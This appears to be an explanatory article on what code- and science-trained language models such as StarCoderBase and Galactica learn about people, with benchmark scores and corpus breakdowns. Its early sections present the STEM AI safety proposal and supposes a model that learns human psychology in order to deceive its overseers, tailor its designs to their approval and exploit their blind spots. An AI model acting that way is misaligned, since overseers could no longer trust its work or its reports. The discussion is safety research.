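# What Code-Trained and Science-Trained Models Know About People

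## What is restricted training, and what counts as knowing about people?

Restricted training means pretraining a language model only on chosen kinds of data, such as computer code or scientific papers, so that it does not learn about other things. Some AI safety researchers are interested in it because a model that has learned chemistry but nothing about people should be bad at deceiving them. Much of the evidence on whether such training leaves a model ignorant of people comes from studies done for other purposes.

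Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. Developers collect a body of data, the corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. For each stretch of the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. (Masked language models, an older design, instead predict a hidden token in the middle of a sentence.) After billions of repetitions, the weights encode many of the regularities in the corpus, including facts, because a model that encodes who wrote *Hamlet* predicts sentences about the play better. Developers don't choose these facts individually. The usual corpus is a large slice of the internet. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*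 (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes corpora that included all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites. Fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, adapts the pretrained model to a task.

### STEM AI and the case against modelling humans

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a plan of this sort called STEM AI. Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect the inside of a network, to check that the model was not representing anything outside its sandbox.

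Hubinger's main reason is that a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour would have much less ability to trick the people in charge of it. He adds that humans are agents, things that pursue goals, and that a model which has to represent agents is more likely to turn into one. He does not claim that the restriction makes a system safe. He thinks it likely that the best possible STEM AI would, in the limit, have goals at odds with ours, and hopes that the absence of human modelling would make it easier to stop this from happening in practice. (He also had doubts about how useful such a system would be.)

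He referred readers to Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for the longer argument. They worry mainly that an AI system's work is harder to check if the system has learned about people. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system has learned about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it has also learned what people approve of, the design may look good because the system fitted it to their approval, so the inspection is much weaker evidence. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

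Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a faulty system with a good psychological model of humans could work out which mistakes its overseers tend to make and which loopholes they would miss. They give less weight to the concerns that detailed models of people might themselves be beings whose treatment matters morally, and that a system built to predict people might develop agent-like parts. They think the added risk from agent-like parts is small.

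Their post also gives reason for caution about testing the idea on existing models. They concede that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who set them. They contrast an AI that trains in a virtual world generated by an algorithm, which they think is unlikely to develop human models, with one that trains on text and video made by humans. Code and scientific papers are text made by humans. Hubinger also wrote of training on problems, whereas the code and science models that developers have built learned from whole documents. These models are at best a rough stand-in for STEM AI.

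### Five kinds of knowledge

"Knowing about people" covers several abilities, and a model can have some without the others. *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), a paper that introduced a reading test, opens with a story that helps to distinguish them. Jessica is sitting in her rocking chair on her eightieth birthday, excited because her granddaughter Annie is coming over in the afternoon.

Understanding this story requires enough natural language to see that "she" is Jessica and that "turning 80" gives an age. Commonsense knowledge is what people take for granted about everyday objects, events and motives: birthdays bring visitors, and a granddaughter is younger than her grandmother. Social knowledge concerns groups, roles and stereotypes. The rocking chair is an example, since it reflects how writers picture eighty-year-olds more than what eighty-year-olds are like. Facts about named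 individuals are another kind of knowledge. Understanding the story requires none, because Jessica is invented, but a corpus may well contain a real person's name, employer and e-mail address.

Now suppose that Annie has secretly organised a party. To continue the story, you have to remember that Jessica expects a quiet visit while Annie knows about the party, and predict what Jessica will do because of her mistake. Reasoning about what someone believes or intends is part of social knowledge, but it needs separate treatment because it matters most to STEM AI. Deceiving someone means giving them a false belief and relying on how they will act on it. A model could be very good at this without knowing any facts about real people, and being able to reproduce ten thousand e-mail addresses might not make it any better.

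The argument about audits depends on an even narrower kind of knowledge, that of what a judge will accept. A model could learn this from a record of which code changes reviewers approved, without reading about things like birthdays. The other kinds are still relevant, since it is hard to persuade anyone without language, but a finding about one kind does not carry over to the rest, and most of the available tests were built for the kinds that matter less.

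### What the tests measure

In practice, saying that a model knows something means that it scores above the chance level on a test, which is the score it would get by guessing. Five tests matter for what follows, and developers of restricted models have used several of them. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) tested a model trained on computer code on MMLU, CoQA and StereoSet, among others.

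Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU, a test with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. Online workers without special training got 34.5%, and the team put expert performance at roughly 89.8%. Only some subjects, such as psychology, sociology and moral scenarios, are about people, and a model can beat 25% overall by being good at physics. Scores on those subjects are therefore better evidence of what a model knows about people than the average is. They are also noisier, because a subject may have only 100 test questions, and with so few, a guesser's score will often be four or more points away from 25% by luck.

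Low MMLU scores are harder to interpret than high ones. OpenAI's GPT-3, which learned from general text, came in four sizes. The three smaller models, with up to 13 billion weights, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would produce. They had processed an enormous amount of writing about people, so ignorance of people cannot explain their low scores.

CoQA tests reading by giving the model a passage and a chain of short questions, such as "who had a birthday?" and "how old would she be?", which it answers in free text. The score, F1, measures word overlap with a human answer. It combines the share of the model's words that match the human answer with the share of the human answer's words that the model found. If the human answer is "Annie, Melanie and Josh" and the model gives "Annie and Josh", all three of the model's words match and it has found three of the four words, for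 an F1 of about 0.86. Humans score 88.8%. The test has no ordinary chance level, but a system that always answered "yes" would get about 11%, because that is how often "yes" is the answer.

Most CoQA answers can be found in the passage, so a good score shows command of English more than knowledge about life. Some questions do require common sense. In a sample of 150 questions, Reddy and colleagues found that 27.2% had no verbal cue in the text and needed inference. In one example, a reader must decide whether a character was loud and boisterous from a line comparing his footsteps to a cat's.

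StereoSet tests for social stereotypes, which Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, define as over-generalised beliefs about a particular group. It has 16,995 items about gender, profession, race and religion, written by American crowdworkers. Each offers three continuations. For the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" they are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (nonsense). Two scores come out. The language score *lms* is the percentage of cases in which the model gives a meaningful option a higher probability than the nonsense. The stereotype score *ss* is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the opposite. The ideal is 100 for the first and 50 for the second, and a combined score puts them together:

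icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 72.

A model that picks at random gets 50 on all three StereoSet scores. A stereotype score of 50 can therefore come from a model that reads English well and has no preference, or from one that cannot read English at all, and you need the language score to distinguish them. StereoSet measures preference, so even the first model may know the stereotype well, just as many people can list stereotypes they do not act on.

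*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania et al., 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. For example, one sentence describes a discovery one would not expect from a female astrophysicist, and the other replaces "female" with "male". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the more stereotyping sentence as more likely, and the mark is again 50%. Three masked models with general pretraining, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 60.5, 64.1 and 67.0. Sampling error is a little over one point on the full set but more than six points on the disability category, which has only 60 pairs.

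Nangia and colleagues criticized StereoSet for comparing the probabilities of the words that differ, because a name like John can then score higher than a name like Shaniqua merely by being more common in the corpus. Their benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, holds the differing words fixed and compares the probability of everything else. This works for masked models, but they knew of no tractable way to do it for models that read from left to right, such as the code models discussed below. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers now score such models on CrowS-Pairs anyway, using sentence probabilities. These scores again depend on how common each name is, which could matter for models trained on software repositories, where the names are largely those of programmers.

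Both sets cover only American stereotypes, and *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) rightly treats a clean result on them as incomplete evidence. In the CrowS-Pairs paper, the weakest of the three language models had the lowest bias score, which the team took as consistent with their intuition that models learn about society as they learn language. If so, restricted training can't teach a model English without also teaching it stereotypes. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from three models that also differ in size and training data.

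BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tasks, ranging from linguistics and mathematics to commonsense reasoning. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed them. The tasks differ in form and therefore in chance level, so no single chance level applies to the whole collection. A five-option test such as CommonsenseQA has a chance level of 20%, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes. An average score on BIG-bench is meaningful only when compared with another model's average.

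None of this covers facts about named individuals. Researchers test for those by trying to make a model reproduce personal details from its corpus. MMLU, CoQA, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs were not designed to measure reasoning about beliefs and intentions. Some BIG-bench tasks may touch on it, but an average over 204 tasks won't show how a model did on those tasks.

### Sorting models by training history

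Some code models were never trained on a general corpus, and others started out as ordinary language models, so the term "code model" is a poor guide to a model's training data.

StarCoderBase is one of the models trained from scratch on restricted data. BigCode, an open research collaboration, pretrained it on one trillion tokens from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed software repositories from GitHub. Its sibling StarCoder was trained further on Python code, but it still counts as restricted because neither stage used a general corpus. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) reports that CodeParrot, a much smaller model, was trained only on Python files. Galactica's developers trained it on a curated scientific corpus instead of a web crawl, as they explain in *Galactica* (2022).

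Other models, such as OpenAI's original Codex, had general pretraining first and technical data afterwards. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, started from GPT-3 models because these already had "strong natural language representations", and continued training them on Python files. Surprisingly, starting from GPT-3 did not improve the results. It only made training converge faster, so the team kept doing this in all later experiments.

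Google's Minerva, a model for quantitative problems, had the same kind of training history. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) continued training PaLM, a general model, on a mixture of 47.5% mathematical web pages, 47.5% scientific preprints and 5% general text. So Minerva's training included ordinary prose both before and during the technical stage.

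Mixed models are trained on code and general text together from the start. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were trained on the Pile, a varied text collection that was about 8% GitHub code. Developers have commonly mixed code with general text since 2020, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025).

Only training from scratch gives clean evidence about what restricted data teaches. Codex was built by training GPT-3 further on Python files, so if it scored 62 on CrowS-Pairs, the preference for stereotypes could come from either stage. If it scored 50, which indicates no preference, the Python training might have overwritten one that GPT-3 had. Testing GPT-3 as well would show what the extra code changed, but not what code alone would have taught. A model trained on mixed data has no earlier stage to compare. StarCoderBase was trained from scratch, so if it scored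 62 and the result was not an artefact of the scoring, the preference came from its corpus.

That reasoning works better for high scores than for low ones. Models trained from scratch on code tend to be small (CodeParrot has at most 1.5 billion weights, StarCoderBase 15.5 billion), and the 13-billion-weight GPT-3 scored at chance on MMLU even though it was trained on a general corpus. So a low score is evidence about the training data only when compared with the score of a general model of similar size.

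High scores can also mislead. The MMLU and CrowS-Pairs questions are on GitHub, so a model trained on GitHub data may have seen them. Chen and colleagues wrote their programming problems by hand for this reason. Software repositories also contain comments, documentation and arguments between developers. When StarCoderBase does well on a test about people, it learned what it needed from its training corpus, but the score alone does not show whether it learned from the code or from the English around it.

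## How much ordinary language do code and science data contain?

Li and colleagues report that "roughly 20%" of the training tokens for StarCoderBase, a code model, were ordinary language: 10% Markdown, 7% GitHub issues, 4% HTML and 2% notebooks. Those figures add up to 23%, so 20% is slightly low. Ordinary language inside technical data is called embedded natural language. It also includes the comments and names inside code files, which the 20% leaves out.

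### The text in StarCoder's corpus

In the paper's data tables, Markdown, GitHub issues, HTML and notebooks add up to about 172 GB out of a total of 799 GB. Markdown is a simple format for text with headings and lists, which programmers use mostly for README files that explain what a project does and how to install it. GitHub issues are public threads where people report bugs, ask for features and discuss both. HTML is the format of web pages, and a notebook is a document that mixes code with explanations and results.

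| Source | Volume | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 74.9 GB | sample code, tables, links |
| GitHub issues | 54.4 GB | error logs, code snippets |
| HTML | 29.4 GB | markup |
| Notebooks | 13.1 GB | code and its output |
| Total | 171.8 GB | |

So 172 GB is an upper limit on the ordinary language in these sources. HTML has the lowest proportion of ordinary language. Li's team kept an HTML file only if visible text made up at least 20% of the file, which helped cut the HTML from 147 GB to 29 GB. At that minimum, the 29 GB could contain as little as about 6 GB of text.

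The issue threads are probably the richest source on how people behave. Li's team removed bot messages and non-English threads, and kept conversations between two or more people along with shorter threads by a single author. They replaced usernames with numbered placeholders, so it is still clear who is replying to whom. That left about 31 million threads, in which people ask for help, lose patience and disagree.

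The 172 GB is more than four times as much text as GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was trained on. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on WebText, 40 GB of text from slightly over 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and do rudimentary reading comprehension. It scored 55 on the CoQA test without seeing any of the test's training examples. Even the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, had not learned all it could from those 40 GB.

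StarCoder's text sources total 172 GB, more than four times the size of WebText. Even if only a quarter of that were prose, it would be 43 GB, more than all of WebText. So StarCoderBase had enough English to learn the language. It is less clear whether it had enough to learn about people, because README files are mostly about software, while WebText includes a politician's deleted post and an interview about perfume.

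The comparison should use the size of the corpus, because StarCoderBase was trained on the same data several times, and repetition helps a model learn a fact but doesn't add new ones. The model processed one trillion tokens, and a fifth of that would be 200 billion tokens of text. But *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes its new corpus of 913 billion unique tokens as four times the size of the first StarCoder set. The first set therefore had about 230 billion unique tokens, and the model went through it a little over four times. A fifth of that set is about 50 billion distinct tokens of text.

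### The words inside the code

The other 628 GB counts as code, but it also contains English. About 32 GB consists of commits, which are saved changes to a project. Each has a message in which the programmer describes the change, because Li's team removed commits without one. Another 8.5 GB is in reStructuredText and TeX, formats that people use for manuals and papers.

Ordinary code files also contain words that the computer doesn't need. Comments are notes to other programmers, docstrings describe what a function does, and programmers choose names for functions and variables. Here is an invented example:

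```python
def remind_nurse(patient, nurse):
    """Ask the nurse to phone patients who live alone on their birthday."""
    # not before 9, Mrs Bell complained about being woken up
    if patient.lives_alone and patient.is_birthday and not patient.has_visitor:
        nurse.send_text(patient.first_name, patient.phone)
```

Someone who knew nothing about people could learn quite a lot from these five lines:

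- Nurses look after patients, and sometimes phone them.
- Some people live alone, and this matters more on their birthday.
- A visitor makes the call unnecessary, so the point of the call is probably company.
- People may be asleep before nine. They dislike being woken, and they complain about it to whoever is responsible.
- A woman may go by "Mrs" and a surname in one place and by her first name in another.

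(The function never checks the time, so the comment may be left over from an older version.) Now take the words out:

```python
def f(a, b):
    if a.c and a.d and not a.e:
        b.g(a.h, a.i)
```

The computer does the same thing with this version, as long as the rest of the program uses the new field names. Everything on the list came from words written for human readers. A developer of a restricted model could delete comments automatically and scramble the names, but the model would then learn to write code that people can hardly read.

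The data tables count whole files, so it is hard to tell how much of the 628 GB is comments. Comments and docstrings would need to make up only 6.4% of it to match the 40 GB of WebText. That share seems easy to reach in code that people publish for others to use, though this is a guess. Names are even harder to count, because a name like `lives_alone` is both a working part of the program and two English words.

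### Has the share grown?

For StarCoder 2, Lozhkov and colleagues built a new corpus, The Stack v2, from the source code archive of the non-profit Software Heritage. They also added sources other than code. The corpus for their largest model includes English Wikipedia (6.1 billion tokens), scientific preprints (30.3 billion), mathematical web pages (14.4 billion), questions and answers from the programming site Stack Overflow (10.3 billion) and software documentation (1.6 billion). Together these come to about 63 billion tokens.

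Markdown, HTML, issues, notebooks and the new sources make up roughly 23% of the corpus by tokens, little changed from 21.5% of the first StarCoder's corpus by volume. The paper gives Markdown and HTML in gigabytes and the other sources in tokens, so adding them takes a conversion. Code review data appears in both units, as 67.3 GB and 19.5 billion tokens, or about 3.4 bytes per token. At that rate, the 244 GB of Markdown and 99 GB of HTML are about 100 billion tokens. Issues add 11 billion, notebooks 33 billion and the new sources 63 billion, for a total of about 207 billion. The estimate is rough because prose and code don't have the same number of bytes per token.

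The amount of text grew from about 50 billion distinct tokens to about 207 billion. Markdown, issues, HTML and notebooks fell from 21.5% to about 16% of the corpus, and the new sources made up the difference.

The share of ordinary language also depends on what developers discard. After Lozhkov and colleagues removed duplicates, their collection held 2,420 GB of HTML, more than twice as much as any other language they list. They cut this to about 100 GB because they associated HTML with web pages and expected Markdown to contain more documentation. Without that cut, StarCoder 2's code data would have included far more ordinary web pages.

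The smallest StarCoder 2 model, with 3 billion weights, was not trained on Wikipedia, the preprints, or the mathematical web pages. The team reasoned that a small model has limited capacity and should be trained on less varied data. This model is therefore the closest of the three to restricted training, although its data did include Stack Overflow.

Code reviews may be the most relevant addition for the argument about audits. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which other developers discuss before they accept it. StarCoder 2's corpus has 19.5 billion tokens of pull requests, including reviewers' comments and a marker for whether a reviewer approved the change. The team dropped requests that developers had not approved or merged, so the corpus mostly contains successful proposals. Stack Overflow answers likewise came with their vote counts and, in some cases, a label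 for the answer the questioner had selected.

Kumar and Garrabrant worried about a system that learns what its overseers approve of. To predict these 30 billion tokens well, a model has to learn what reviewers object to and which answers people like, so this data is probably more relevant to their concern than all of Wikipedia.

### Galactica's corpus

Galactica, the science model, had a corpus of 106 billion tokens. *Galactica* breaks it down as follows:

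| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 88 billion | 83.0% |
| Code | 7 billion | 6.9% |
| Reference material | 7 billion | 6.5% |
| Knowledge bases | 2 billion | 2.0% |
| Filtered web text | 1 billion | 1.0% |
| Prompts | 0.4 billion | 0.3% |
| Other | 0.2 billion | 0.2% |

This corpus is less than half the size of the first StarCoder corpus, but it contains more prose. It has 88 billion tokens of papers, compared with about 50 billion tokens of text in StarCoder's corpus. Most of a typical paper is sentences, even with its equations and citations. A science corpus is mostly ordinary language on selected subjects, some of them about people, such as medicine and psychology.

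Even the small rows contain everyday content. The prompts are worked examples of tasks that the developers mixed into pretraining. They include GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems that is also in StarCoder 2's corpus. Such problems tend to be about people who shop, share things out and get paid by the hour.

The knowledge bases in the corpus hold records of proteins and chemical compounds, but these records can include ordinary English. *Galactica* shows one from the database UniProt, for a human collagen protein. It begins with the protein's amino acid sequence, written as a long string of letters, followed by an English summary with the name of the protein, the gene and the organism, *Homo sapiens*. A paragraph on function explains that this collagen is essential for the normal development of the skeleton in the embryo, for growth, and for the ability of cartilage to resist compression.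 The record also includes a citation with a paper's title and an author's surname. A model that learns to predict this record learns some biochemistry, and also that human beings start as embryos, have skeletons and grow.

The sequence can easily take up more tokens than the English. Galactica treats each amino acid as a separate token, and the record lists a binding site at position 1301, so the sequence takes up at least 1,301 tokens. The English still matters because it links the string of letters to a meaning. A chemical formula can also be written as a line of text, such as C(C(=O)O)N for glycine, and Galactica learned to predict systematic chemical names from such formulas without separate training for the task.

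The developers chose this mixture so that researchers could ask the model about molecules in plain language. They wrapped the sequences in special markers to include them in ordinary documents. Someone building a STEM AI could remove the annotations, but would lose the link they provide between sequence and function.

### How little text can be enough

All these corpora contain billions of tokens of ordinary language, and research on cross-lingual ability suggests that a model can learn a good deal from far less. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) asked why models supposedly trained only on English do surprisingly well in other languages. They ran a language classifier over each line of the training corpora and found text in other languages. It made up about 0.78% of the corpus of RoBERTa, one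 of the masked models from the CrowS-Pairs study, or 222 million tokens.

They then tested what the models had learned, partly by part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on). They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its output. Because the classifier sees labelled examples in the test language, its results need to be compared with a baseline. Their baseline gave each word its most common label.

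RoBERTa's corpus of more than 28 billion tokens included about 1 million tokens of Serbian and 1.5 million of the closely related Croatian. RoBERTa got 94.8% of Serbian labels right, compared with 82.5% for the baseline and 92.7% for mBERT, which Google had deliberately trained on many languages. BERT, whose corpus had fewer than 5,000 tokens of the two languages combined, got about 85%. The stray text is a plausible cause of the ten-point gap between BERT and RoBERTa, though other differences between the models could explain part of it. About 7,000 tokens of Basque were too few for RoBERTa to beat the baseline in that language, where it scored 72.7% to the baseline's 77.6%.

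Among the languages tested, RoBERTa did better on those with more stray text in its corpus, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for the smaller version and 0.67 for the larger. For Google's T5, the correlation was only 0.13, which could be chance. Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute this partly to T5's vocabulary, which turns many non-Latin characters into a blank placeholder. They did not retrain any model on a cleaned corpus, which would test directly whether the stray text caused the results.

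Learning Serbian grammar is very different from learning about people. A model can learn that "nurse" is a noun without learning what a nurse does, and RoBERTa already had 28 billion tokens of English to build on. The comparison is still useful because text sources made up a share of StarCoder's corpus more than 25 times as large as the share of foreign text in RoBERTa's. At 172 GB, those sources are also slightly larger than the five collections behind RoBERTa put together, which total about 161 GB.

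The study also shows that filters can miss text in other languages. OpenWebText is an open imitation of WebText, and according to Hugging Face, its makers removed non-English pages with a classifier called FastText. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer ran FastText over the same corpus line by line, it still flagged 18.6 million tokens as non-English. They read 200 of the flagged lines and found that 182 contained non-English text and 18 did not.

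Filtering is hard partly because a page that is mostly English can still contain other languages. Radford and colleagues give examples from WebText, including a man who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A filter that judges whole pages will keep that page, and the model will train on the French in it. Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubt that anyone can train a truly monolingual model at scale. Filtering out knowledge about people would be harder still, because a classifier can recognise French by its spelling, whereas the comment about Mrs Bell looks like any other line in a code file.

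## What do models trained on code repositories know about people?

The tests on StarCoderBase suggest that software repositories alone can teach a model good English, a modest amount of general knowledge and a preference for common stereotypes. They provide much weaker evidence about whether such a model can reason about what people believe.

Li and colleagues compared StarCoderBase with models of roughly similar size whose training included general text. Meta's LLaMA models were trained mostly on general text, and GPT-NeoX was trained on the Pile, a text collection that was about 8% code. CodeGen-Multi was trained on the Pile and then on code in six programming languages. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for CoQA. On either stereotype test, a score of 50 means no preference.

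| Model | Weights | MMLU | CoQA | StereoSet, stereotype score | StereoSet, language score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase | 15.5 billion | 34.2 | 67 | 55.5 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| CodeGen-Multi | 16 billion | 27.8 | 59 | 61.3 | 87.3 | 59.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 32.9 | 73 | – | – | – |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 35.1 | 71 | – | – | – |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 46.9 | 73 | 63.4 | 87.6 | 67.8 |
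| Guessing | – | 25 | – | 50 | 50 | 50 |

### Exam questions

If a model either knows an answer or guesses among MMLU's four options, then StarCoderBase knew about 12% of the answers, compared with 11% for GPT-NeoX, 13% for LLaMA-7B and 29% for LLaMA-13B.

Whether code looks like poor training data here depends on which of these models you compare StarCoderBase with. LLaMA-13B did far better with fewer weights. GPT-NeoX did slightly worse, though it had more weights and was trained mostly on general text. The 13-billion-weight GPT-3 did little better than chance. LLaMA-13B is probably the fairest comparison, because it came out in the same year as StarCoderBase and developers were very quickly getting better at training models.

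CodeGen-Multi has the oddest result. It was trained on general text before the extra code, yet it answered only about 4% of the questions correctly. The later code training may have overwritten some of what it had learned, or its developers may have trained it less well. StarCoder, which is StarCoderBase trained on another 35 billion tokens of Python, scored 33.9%, so in that case the extra code barely lowered the score.

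StarCoderBase probably knows some of the answers in subjects like law, psychology or history, but Li and colleagues give only an average over all 57 subjects, which doesn't show how many. Some of its 12% surely comes from computing and mathematics. A model that got 53% on the technical third of the questions and guessed on the rest would also average 34.2%. StarCoderBase is unlikely to have done that well on the technical questions, though, because it solved about a fifth of school mathematics problems on a single try.

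Models can also use clues in the answer options, for example if the right answer tends to be the longest. The usual check is to hide the question and measure how often the model still answers correctly. Li and colleagues do not report this baseline. The CodeGen-Multi result is a rough substitute, because that model saw the same options and scored only 2.8 points above random guessing. The clues can't help a model of this size much, unless StarCoderBase is unusually good at spotting them.

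A more serious worry is that the corpus contained the test questions. Li and colleagues removed files that contained material from five coding and mathematics tests, but did not do this for MMLU, CoQA, StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs. Their other filters probably removed most copies anyway, because benchmarks usually circulate as large data files in formats such as CSV and JSON. The corpus does not include CSV files, and the team kept a JSON file only if it had between 50 and 5,000 characters, which leaves room for perhaps a dozen or two exam questions. Some questions could still have come in through notebooks, issue threads or programs that quote them, but a whole test set seems unlikely.

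### Reading and everyday situations

CoQA is less vulnerable to both problems because the model has to answer from a given passage. StarCoderBase scored 67 without any worked examples. The largest GPT-2, trained on 40 GB of web pages, scored 55, and humans score 88.8. StarCoderBase has therefore learned more than programming keywords. It can follow a page of ordinary prose about a grandmother's birthday, for example, and often pick out who came to visit.

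The score is weaker evidence of common sense. In the sample analysed in the CoQA paper, 27.2% of questions had no verbal cue in the passage and needed inference. A model that failed all of those and answered every other question perfectly would score about 73, higher than StarCoderBase's score. StarCoderBase probably got some of the inference questions right and some of the easy ones wrong, but the total score doesn't show how many of each.

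None of the language tests in the StarCoder paper measures commonsense knowledge on its own. The nearest is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One of Li and colleagues' prompts includes a problem of this type, in which a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. To answer 74, you have to know that returned loaves add to the bakery's stock, which the problem doesn't state.

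When StarCoderBase reasoned through GSM8K problems in English, it solved 8.4% of them. When it wrote a Python program and a computer ran the program, it solved 21.5%. LLaMA-13B solved 17.8% in English and 16.9% with programs. The stories are the same either way, so StarCoderBase must have understood many that it got wrong in English. For a model like this, a test that demands reasoning in English can make its grasp of everyday situations look worse than it is. (GSM8K is also one of the five tests that Li and colleagues removed from the corpus, so these scores are fairly clean.)

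The paper also reports nine reasoning scores from HELM, a Stanford test suite. StarCoderBase generally did substantially better than the other models with public weights, some of which were more than ten times its size. Li and colleagues speculate that the mixture of code and natural language in its training data helped.

But most of that success came on tasks with no people in them. StarCoderBase got 85.4% on a task about closing brackets in the right order, the best score of any model in the comparison, and 44.0% on puzzles with abstract symbols. It did less well on the tasks that involve people:

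- bAbI consists of short artificial stories in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. StarCoderBase got 50.4%, about the same as OPT, a general model with 175 billion weights (50.7%). The best model in the comparison got 68.6%.
- LSAT questions come from the American law school entrance exam and have five options, so guessing gets 20%. StarCoderBase got 19.0%, and no model got more than 23.3%.
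- Legal Support asks which of two court cases better supports an argument. StarCoderBase got 53.2%, barely more than a coin flip.

The bAbI result is mildly interesting because a code model matched a general model eleven times its size at keeping track of characters in a story. We can learn very little about training data from the two legal results, because the general models mostly failed too.

### Stereotypes and insults

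On StereoSet, StarCoderBase preferred the stereotype to its opposite 55.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for LLaMA-13B. Its language score was only 1.4 points lower than LLaMA's. Li and colleagues conclude that worse English doesn't fully explain its weaker preference for stereotypes, which seems right.

One quoted item shows why small differences in these scores are hard to interpret. The sentence "our housekeeper is ___" can be completed with "Mexican" (the stereotype), "Italian" (its opposite) or "computer" (nonsense). It isn't clear why Italian is the opposite of Mexican. A model could prefer "Mexican" because of a stereotype, because many American housekeepers do come from Mexico, or because the word is more common in its corpus. A model trained on millions of README files has probably seen "computer" far more often than either nationality, so it needs some knowledge of English to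 reject that option.

CrowS-Pairs gives a less flattering result, a score of 61.9. The sampling error is a little over one point, so chance cannot explain the distance from 50. (The paper's text attributes this score to StarCoderBase, but the column heading reads "StarCoder".) BERT, which was trained on general text, scored 60.5 under a different scoring method. Unless the scoring creates the preference for stereotypes, the code model learned it from repositories, the only data it was trained on.

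The two tests disagree about which stereotypes the model prefers most:

| Category | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.8 | 50.8 |
| Race | 56.5 | 64.0 |
| Religion | 55.7 | 74.3 |

Of the three categories, gender shows the strongest preference for stereotypes on StereoSet and the weakest on CrowS-Pairs. CodeGen-Multi is more stereotyped than the other code model on StereoSet but slightly less on CrowS-Pairs. LLaMA-13B has the strongest preference overall on both tests. The scores therefore support the rough claim that a code model picks up American stereotypes but prefers them less strongly than a general model does. They can't support finer claims, such as whether software repositories are more sexist than racist.

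Li and colleagues also gave three models 10,000 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings that tend to draw offensive replies from language models. They checked the continuations with an automatic classifier and a list of offensive words.

| Model | Flagged by classifier | Contains a listed word |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase | 0.42% | 1.12% |
| CodeGen-Multi | 0.21% | 0.82% |
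| LLaMA-13B | 0.74% | 1.43% |

About 112 of StarCoderBase's replies contained an offensive word, though some will be false alarms because the list can flag harmless uses. The test measures how readily a model writes offensive words, and a model may know many insults but rarely use them, so a low rate is poor evidence that it doesn't know them. For example, CodeGen-Multi had the lowest rate of the three, although it had been trained on the Pile.

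### Models that saw only code files

StarCoderBase's training corpus included Markdown, web pages and issue threads. PolyCoder, introduced in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, had much less natural language to learn from. Its developers took the most popular GitHub repositories in 12 programming languages, kept only the files in each project's main language, and trained a model with 2.7 billion weights from scratch on the resulting 254 GB. The paper lists the source of PolyCoder's natural language knowledge as "Learned from comments in the code".

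The developers tested PolyCoder only on code, but one of the tests, HumanEval, involves some reading. Each of its 164 problems has a short English description of what a function should do, and a computer checks whether the model's program works. PolyCoder solved 5.6% of the problems on the first attempt and 17.7% with 100 attempts. GPT-Neo, a model of the same size trained on the Pile, solved 6.4% and 21.4%.

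A model whose only exposure to English was in code files performed nearly as well as one trained on the Pile. This is weak evidence about English, though, because the function's name and arguments also reveal a lot about what the code should do. The developers think the extra text may have helped GPT-Neo, but GPT-Neo was also trained on more Python, 4.3 billion tokens to PolyCoder's 2.5 billion. Among the smallest models, PolyCoder did better, solving 2.1% on the first attempt with 160 million weights, while GPT-Neo solved 0.75% with 125 million.

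DeepMind's AlphaCode is a better test of reading. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, pretrained it on 715 GB of code files from GitHub in 12 programming languages, then fine-tuned it on 13,328 programming competition problems and people's solutions to them. A competition problem is several paragraphs of English, and it often begins with a short story that has nothing to do with the solution. One starts "Polycarp must pay exactly n burles at the checkout".

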